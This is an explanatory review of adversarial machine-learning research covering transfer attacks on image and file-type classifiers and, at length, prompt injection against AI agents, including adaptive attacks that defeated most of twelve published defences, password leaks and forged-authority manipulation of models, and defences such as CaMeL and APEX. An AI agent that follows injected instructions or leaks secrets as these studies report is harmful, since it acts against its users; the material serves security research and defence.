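The target's defences affect which surrogate works best. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers. The table shows average error rates for one of the strongest attacks. The "defended" models come from the RobustBench leaderboard.

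| Images | Surrogate | Errors by undefended targets | Errors by defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 85.6% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 29.8% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet | No attack | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

Attackers generally did better when their surrogate matched the target. How robust the surrogate was didn't seem to matter, as long as it had some defence.

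Transfer also depends on the types of model involved, and it can be easier in one direction than the other. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that attacks built on a vision transformer fooled a convolutional network much more often than the reverse. But large differences in design don't guarantee protection. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) used simple surrogates to attack language models used to detect malicious network traffic. Attacks built on logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, and those built on decision trees succeeded 50.1%.

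Evidence is mixed on whether using more surrogates helps an attack. More surrogates made the attack on Magika much more effective, but Gupta and colleagues saw no clear benefit from using up to seven image classifiers.

*On the robustness of malware detectors to adversarial samples* reports that there is no consensus on whether malware altered to evade one detector also evades others, because altering a program without breaking it is so difficult. The attack on Magika avoids much of this difficulty by changing only bytes that the program doesn't need.

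Secret keys also reduce transfer between image classifiers. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models* (2022) tested classifiers that shuffle pixels within small blocks according to a key. Four attacks each succeeded at least 99.8% of the time when the surrogate and target had the same key, but 0.3% to 26% of the time when their keys differed.

### How tests of transfer can mislead

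Researchers can easily underestimate how well attacks transfer if they choose the wrong surrogate model. Most earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates. The best attack that Fenaux and colleagues tried with these raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.6 percentage points, while the best attack with defended surrogates raised it by 17.2 points.

Other test conditions exaggerate transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* criticises a common test in which the attacker may change each colour value by up to 16/255 and any wrong label counts as a success. On ImageNet, even mistaking one breed of terrier for another counts. The paper also tests attacks that must produce a particular wrong label, which is harder. Similarly, a slightly wrong file type might be harmless in Gmail if the file still reached a suitable scanner.

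An average success rate can overstate how well an attack transfers if it includes the surrogate models used to create the attack. In the benchmark from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), the basic attack used four convolutional networks as surrogates and had an average success rate of 66.8% over 13 models and defences. Those 13 include the four surrogates, which the attack fooled almost every time. Without them, the average is 52.2%, and individual results range from 21% to 94%.

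Tests should also subtract the errors that a model makes without an attack. One defended CIFAR-10 model had an error rate of 29.5% under attack and 12.3% without one, so the attack added 17.2 percentage points.

### What a surrogate reveals, and what can stay secret

In 2010, Nelson asked what attackers can learn about a classifier from a surrogate they train themselves. If evading either one usually takes about the same minimum effort, attackers could find the easiest way to evade the surrogate and start their search against the real classifier from there. The Gmail study suggests that how much a surrogate reveals depends on which parts of the two models match. A surrogate revealed a lot about Magika when the models differed only in their random starting values, but little when Gmail used a secret key. The study covers only one kind of model, and no general theorem seems to predict how much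 a surrogate will reveal.

Nelson raised the related question of which parts of a learner a defender can keep secret. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a key becomes public (*The Taboo Trap*, 2018). Nelson accepted this principle, but a learner has no obvious equivalent of a key.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) proposes two tests for a legitimate secret: the defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and attackers must not be able to extract it by querying the system. The defences in the Gmail study, which Carlini also worked on, are good cases for trying out these tests.

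The secret byte positions fail the second test because attackers could narrow them down by sending files with shifted contents and observing the results. They then needed fewer surrogate models. Random starting values don't help much either, because attackers can succeed without knowing them.

The AES key does better, but may not fully pass either test. Google can generate a new key instantly, but then has to train a new network on files scrambled with it. Fratantonio and colleagues report that training the original Magika took almost seven days on one graphics card. Google has far more computing power and could also keep spare models ready.

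It is unclear whether attackers could extract the key. A single round of AES is easy to break if attackers can see the data before and after scrambling. Gmail's users see only what happens to their files, which reveals much less, but no one has proved that the key would stay secret from someone who observed enough of these outcomes.

The idea of putting a secret key in front of a classifier dates back at least to *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), which warned that keeping the key secret might not be easy. Secrecy is easier for a service like Gmail, which runs the model on its own computers. Antivirus software on a customer's computer would have to include the key, and someone could extract it, much as researchers reverse-engineered Cylance's product. *The Taboo Trap* suggests selling differently keyed versions to ordinary customers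 and to industry, but this helps only if attackers can't get the industrial version.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Nasr and colleagues argue that a deployed defence should make attacks difficult enough that the learned component is no longer the system's weakest link, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of adversarial examples. Gmail has other checks, so an attacker who finds Magika too difficult to fool must get past those or find another way in.

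This defence arguably lacks the security of real encryption. If the key and model leaked, an attacker could again search for changes directly. But the researchers published their method and rely only on the secrecy of one key and the model trained with it, which is much closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than relying on nobody discovering how the system works. The defence is a reasonable choice for Gmail because adversarial training would reduce accuracy so much, but it needs continued testing because there is no proof that it will keep working.

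Google could also make routing mistakes less harmful, for example by having Gmail send a file to several scanners when file-type detectors disagree. This would take more computing time, but an attacker would have to fool every detector in the same way or get past all the scanners chosen.

### Should security models be public?

The public release of Magika made the attack much easier because Gmail used the same parameters. It also let outside developers report problems and build Magika into their own tools. A month after the attack paper, Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reported more than a million downloads a month and support for over 200 file types. According to Google's *Magika* page on GitHub, the anti-malware services VirusTotal and abuse.ch also use Magika.

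Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much a company loses by revealing that its image classifier has a defence. In their ImageNet example, a company that openly uses a defended model has an error rate of 36.4% under attack, because the attacker chooses a defended surrogate. If the company secretly uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time, the attacker can't always choose a matching surrogate, and the expected error rate falls to 36.1%. Across 18 combinations of attack and data set, secrecy helped in 11, by at most 1.04 percentage points.

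That benefit is small and comes only from hiding whether a defence exists. Publishing a production model's parameters is far riskier, as the attack on Magika showed. Nasr and colleagues argue that if the private model is keyed, attackers gain no advantage from the public one, so Google can keep releasing Magika without making Gmail easier to attack.

Other organisations don't get this protection if they run the public model unchanged, because attackers can study an exact copy of it. The researchers released the code for their defence but could not share Google's training data, so anyone who wants a private version must first collect a large set of files. Nasr and colleagues gathered 20 million files from VirusTotal and GitHub to train their surrogates.

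## Prompt injection and agents that read untrusted text

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as an email account, a web browser or a payment system. When a user asks an agent to summarise the day's mail, the model reads text that strangers wrote. If a message contains instructions, the model may follow them and forward a private file or send money. Researchers call this prompt injection. It is indirect if the instructions are in material that the agent reads while working, and direct if they are in the user's own message.

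In the Berkeley taxonomy, prompt injection is an attack on a trained model, much like getting spam past a filter. The result can be worse than an unwanted message, though, because an agent acts with the user's permissions. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract sensitive information by email without the victim clicking anything. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) cites research that found injected instructions on public web pages.

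### One channel for instructions and data

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Many websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor could type part of a command and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries, which set the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text, so the database treats that text only as data.

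A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. A developer can put markers around the web page, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples to treat the text between them differently. Natural language also has no grammar that separates instructions from data. "Please send the report by Friday" could be an order to the agent, a colleague's request to the user, or a sentence the user wants translated. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements showing that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably makes current models separate instructions from data.

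Telephone networks once had a similar weakness. Control tones travelled on the same channel as voices, so callers could imitate them, and the industry eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Defenders of AI agents can try to improve the model's judgement, or they can similarly put controls outside the model that limit what the agent does, regardless of the text it reads.

### Twelve defences retested

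*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve defences that mostly rely on a model's judgement. Ten address prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model do something its developer has forbidden. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed collections of known attacks or generic attack programs. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, as Tramèr and colleagues had done for image classifiers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

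| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mark the trusted text, repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, or add an optimised instruction | Over 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; 98% against RPO |
| Training | Train the model on examples of attacks | 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ; 96% against MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | Use a separate model to flag suspicious text | Over 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% against PIGuard |
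| Secret knowledge | Run a hidden test that the attacker is assumed not to know | Every attempt against Data Sentinel; 76% against MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

The originally reported success rate for attacks on MetaSecAlign was 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, banking, travel and chat accounts. Adaptive attacks raised it to 96% on the same benchmark. The figures for different defences aren't directly comparable, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence the way its own paper had. They also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

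Many successful injections looked like ordinary office procedures, so a filter could not catch them without flagging a lot of harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Automatic attacks on text are much less efficient than attacks on images. GCG, the gradient method that Nasr also used against Gmail's file scanner, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise about 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text, including search, reinforcement learning and human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in their online contest collectively succeeded in every one. This compares one program with hundreds of people, so it doesn't measure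 how well a typical person would do.

Agents that use websites have done no better in similar tests. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents with ordinary-looking pop-ups whose buttons led to an attacker's page or download. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, but most of the defences barely reduced the success of fixed attacks either. Adaptation made the biggest difference against SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, raising the attack's success rate from 16% to 81% for agents that also read a page's code. The agents used a small open model, so these figures may not apply to the strongest commercial agents.

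Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their attack pages. It stopped all the original attacks, but it also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other. Few users would tolerate that many false alarms. The researchers also did not report testing attacks adapted to the retrained detector.

### One attempt and a hundred

An attacker can send an agent many messages, or send one message to many agents. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

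1 − (1 − p)^n

A success rate of 1% per attempt gives the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To keep that chance below 1%, a developer would have to reduce the rate per attempt to about 0.01%. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent trials with no successful attacks.

Real attempts aren't independent. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. One likely explanation is that attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. Opus 4.5 is no longer current, and these figures may not describe its successors.

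Attackers can also learn from failure, which makes later attempts more dangerous. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 attempts per contest.

| Defending model | Attack success after one attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

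Success rates were still rising at the fifteenth attempt. In a separate test on three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker with the same number of attempts but no access to that history won none.

The models also have very different weaknesses, which the averages don't show. In a larger test of one scenario, Opus revealed a secret password in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In another, Gemini accepted a forged claim of authority in 26 of 60, while GPT-5.4 did once and Opus never did. Jain and colleagues then told the models, in an added paragraph, to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. This stopped every attack in two scenarios based on forged authority but had no effect in the password scenario.

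The defending model started each attempt with no memory of the previous ones. When the model could remember them, the attacker's successes fell from 31 of 54 contests to 17, which supports Nelson's old idea of watching for a series of probes. An attacker can avoid this defence, like others that record queries, by changing accounts.

The same attack can produce different results when repeated. Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of messages, which worked 67% of the time on the same model and 12% of the time on other models. A model that resists an attack once may therefore still fail when the attack is repeated.

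### Have the problems become harder?

Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made adversarial problems harder. They mark prompt injection as difficult on six of their seven criteria. The exception is whether it is hard to say where one training example ends and another begins.

An attack on an image classifier usually has to keep its changes to the image within a measurable limit. Someone attacking an agent through a web page can use any words, at any length, and can spread the attack over several steps. Without a limit on the attack, researchers have no obvious equivalent of the robustness certificates used for image classifiers, and they mostly train models against known attacks.

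Harm is also hard to define formally, so researchers often use another language model to judge whether a jailbreak has succeeded. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and an attack can fool the judge as well as the model under test. A defence that used the same judge internally would get a perfect score even if the judge was often wrong.

Companies sometimes update their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat an experiment. A commercial product may also combine a model with several hidden filters, which makes it hard to tell what stopped an attack.

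The argument about harm applies better to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an injection often has a clear goal, such as making an agent send an email. A benchmark can check whether the email was sent and doesn't need a model to judge the result. Building a realistic environment for this test is still expensive.

Rando and colleagues also discuss several replies to their argument. One is that the problems may only look harder because researchers have stopped studying toy versions of them. Another is that researchers could invent a budget for text too, such as a maximum length for the injected passage. Rando and colleagues partly agree. They want researchers to state in their papers whether they are studying a real security problem or a simplified scientific one, and they recommend more work on simplified problems because progress is easier to measure.

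Stopping a model from ever producing certain content may be easier than making it classify every input correctly, but an attacker can get around this by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. Blocking content also helps less with agents, since whether an agent should send an email depends on who asked for it.

Some researchers point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but say the worst case has barely improved. The models that Jain and colleagues tested resisted almost every first attempt but failed more often as the attacker kept trying, which is consistent with both views. Companies may also be able to reduce the risk enough by combining safeguards. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but worry that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

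System designers have since taken a more practical approach. They accept that any text the model reads may mislead it, and try to prove limits on what the agent can do afterwards.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's proposal to use two language models. One model plans without access to untrusted text, and the other reads that text but cannot use tools.

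Suppose a user asks an agent to find the invoice number in a supplier's latest email and send it to the accounts department. The planning model sees only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, asks the reading model for the number, and sends the answer to accounts. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. If the email contains instructions to send private files to a stranger, the agent won't send them, because the program has no such step and the reading model can't add one.

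The separation protects the sequence of actions but not the data those actions use, so the email's author can still make the reading model return a false invoice number. This matters more if the user asks the agent to send a private document to an address given in the email, because the email's author then chooses who receives it.

CaMeL labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and carries the labels along as the program runs. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or blocks it. A policy might block sending a private document to any address that came from an email, or require the user's confirmation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to the rest of a computer but doesn't prevent leaks by email if the program is allowed to send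 email.

The policies apply ideas from the 1970s. In Biba's model of integrity, a program that has read untrusted data may not make changes that require a higher level of trust. Anderson's reference monitor is a small, tamper-proof component that checks every access. Other recent systems use the same ideas. FIDES tracks how trustworthy and how confidential data are. Progent checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments, and can do so without changes to the agent. However, it uses a language model to write and update those rules, and an attacker could try to mislead that model.

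### What remains outside the guarantee

CaMeL's guarantee depends on correct labels and policies. If a user copies a stranger's text into a request, the system will treat that text as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they compared specified in enough detail how to label data as they enter from outside.

The guarantee also covers only actions. An injected document can still make an agent give the user a misleading summary, and the user may then act on it. CaMeL was not designed to prevent this.

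A program's actions can reveal private information even if the program never sends that information directly. Suppose a program visits an outside website only if a private file contains a certain word. The website's owner can learn whether the word is there by seeing whether the visit happens. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels of this general kind and acknowledges that the system is vulnerable to them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the system's plans use a restricted form of Python, whose error handling makes it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow. *CaMeLoT* proposes checking plans before they run, using a logic for statements about the order of events.

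Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write out every branch of the task in advance. An attacker then can't add steps, but can alter what appears on the screen so that the agent takes a branch the attacker prefers. In systems with several agents, text that one agent retrieves from a database may also carry an injection to the next.

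Many useful tasks also require untrusted text to influence what an agent does. For example, a user may want the agent to add meetings proposed in emails to a calendar. Agents usually ask the user for approval, but people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. Narisetty and colleagues call handling such tasks the deepest open problem in the area, because nobody has a principled account of which ones an agent can perform securely.

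### How much work the agent can still do

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Later evaluations found much larger losses. The table combines results from He and colleagues, *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) and *APEX* (2026). Its task figures are for agents not under attack, and the attacks in these evaluations did not adapt to CaMeL.

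| Benchmark and model | Source | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | He and colleagues | 57.6% | 38.0% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | Du and colleagues | 86.0% | 42.5% | 62.5% | 0.2% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | *APEX* | 88.7% | 76.3% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4.1 | Du and colleagues | 68.3% | 0.0% | 53.7% | 0.2% |
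| ASB, GPT-4.1 | Du and colleagues | 77.8% | 44.8% | 46.8% | 19.0% |
| DTap, GPT-5.4 | Du and colleagues | 80.7% | 68.7% | 38.7% | 28.4% |

AgentDyn's tasks require an agent to change its plans as it discovers new information, and CaMeL completed none of them. A very low attack success rate means little if the agent can't complete its tasks. He et al. also found that a Gemini agent took 165 seconds per task with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it.

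CaMeL's near-zero attack success rates on AgentDojo don't automatically carry over to new environments, as the successful attacks on ASB and DTap show. Those attacks don't necessarily contradict CaMeL's guarantee, because its policies have to suit the tools in use, and an attack may achieve its goal through actions that the policies allow.

Simpler restrictions can reduce an agent's usefulness just as much. Tool Filter gives an agent only the tools that seem necessary for its task. On DTap it reduced the attack success rate to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 29.0% of its tasks. For computer-use agents, the method in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that these losses will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

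### Low attack rates under adaptive testing

Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that researchers had mostly tested these systems on fixed attacks, just as they had tested the twelve defences that later failed. In Narisetty and colleagues' own small adaptive test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack meant to mislead Progent's rule-writing model succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they tried only one handmade attack, and its disguise may also have made the agent less likely to follow the injection. The agent also completed 27% of its tasks instead of 45%.

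AttriGuard (He et al.) is designed to keep more of the agent's flexibility. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard reruns that step with the untrusted text rewritten so that commands become neutral statements about what the text contains. If the agent no longer proposes a similar call, the original text probably caused the call, so AttriGuard blocks it.

He et al. tested AttriGuard against an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts per case. The attack succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini (6.6%) and 6 of 61 with Llama (9.8%), while competing defences failed in 25% to 82% of cases. Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not help the attacker against AttriGuard on Gemini. All the successful attacks tried to get the agent to visit a particular website, which the agent could mistake for a reasonable way to look something up. With only 61 cases, the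 true attack success rate for Gemini could plausibly be from about 3% to 16%.

RATION, from Du and colleagues at Perplexity and two universities, limits the risk that builds up over a task. It takes strict constraints from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum payment, and estimates a normal number of tool calls from records of similar tasks. It blocks calls that violate a constraint and makes the agent reconsider when its activity is unusually high. On DTap, it reduced attack success from 38.7% to 16.5% with almost no loss of ordinary performance.

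In one part of DTap, attacks optimised against RATION succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time. Most of the successful attacks altered the agent's tool descriptions, which are trusted under RATION's threat model. When Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions before each run, both rates fell to 1.2%. A defender who can't guarantee that the descriptions are unaltered should expect the higher rates.

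*APEX* reports the lowest attack success rates. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, APEX turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and where each piece of information may come from. It checks every action against this contract and plants decoy values in untrusted text. If a decoy appears in a proposed action, the agent has used information that the task did not permit. Adaptive attacks on subsets of three benchmarks never succeeded against APEX, while one of these attacks succeeded 26% of the time against CaMeL. APEX can't prevent harm that the user's request allows, for example when the agent may reply to an email and the attacker influences only what the reply says.

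The developers of AttriGuard, RATION and APEX each ran these adaptive tests on their own system, and independent tests can give very different results. He et al. reported that fixed attacks never succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo or ASB. Du et al., using different models and a different setup, measured attack success rates of 2.5% on AgentDojo and 36.7% on ASB.
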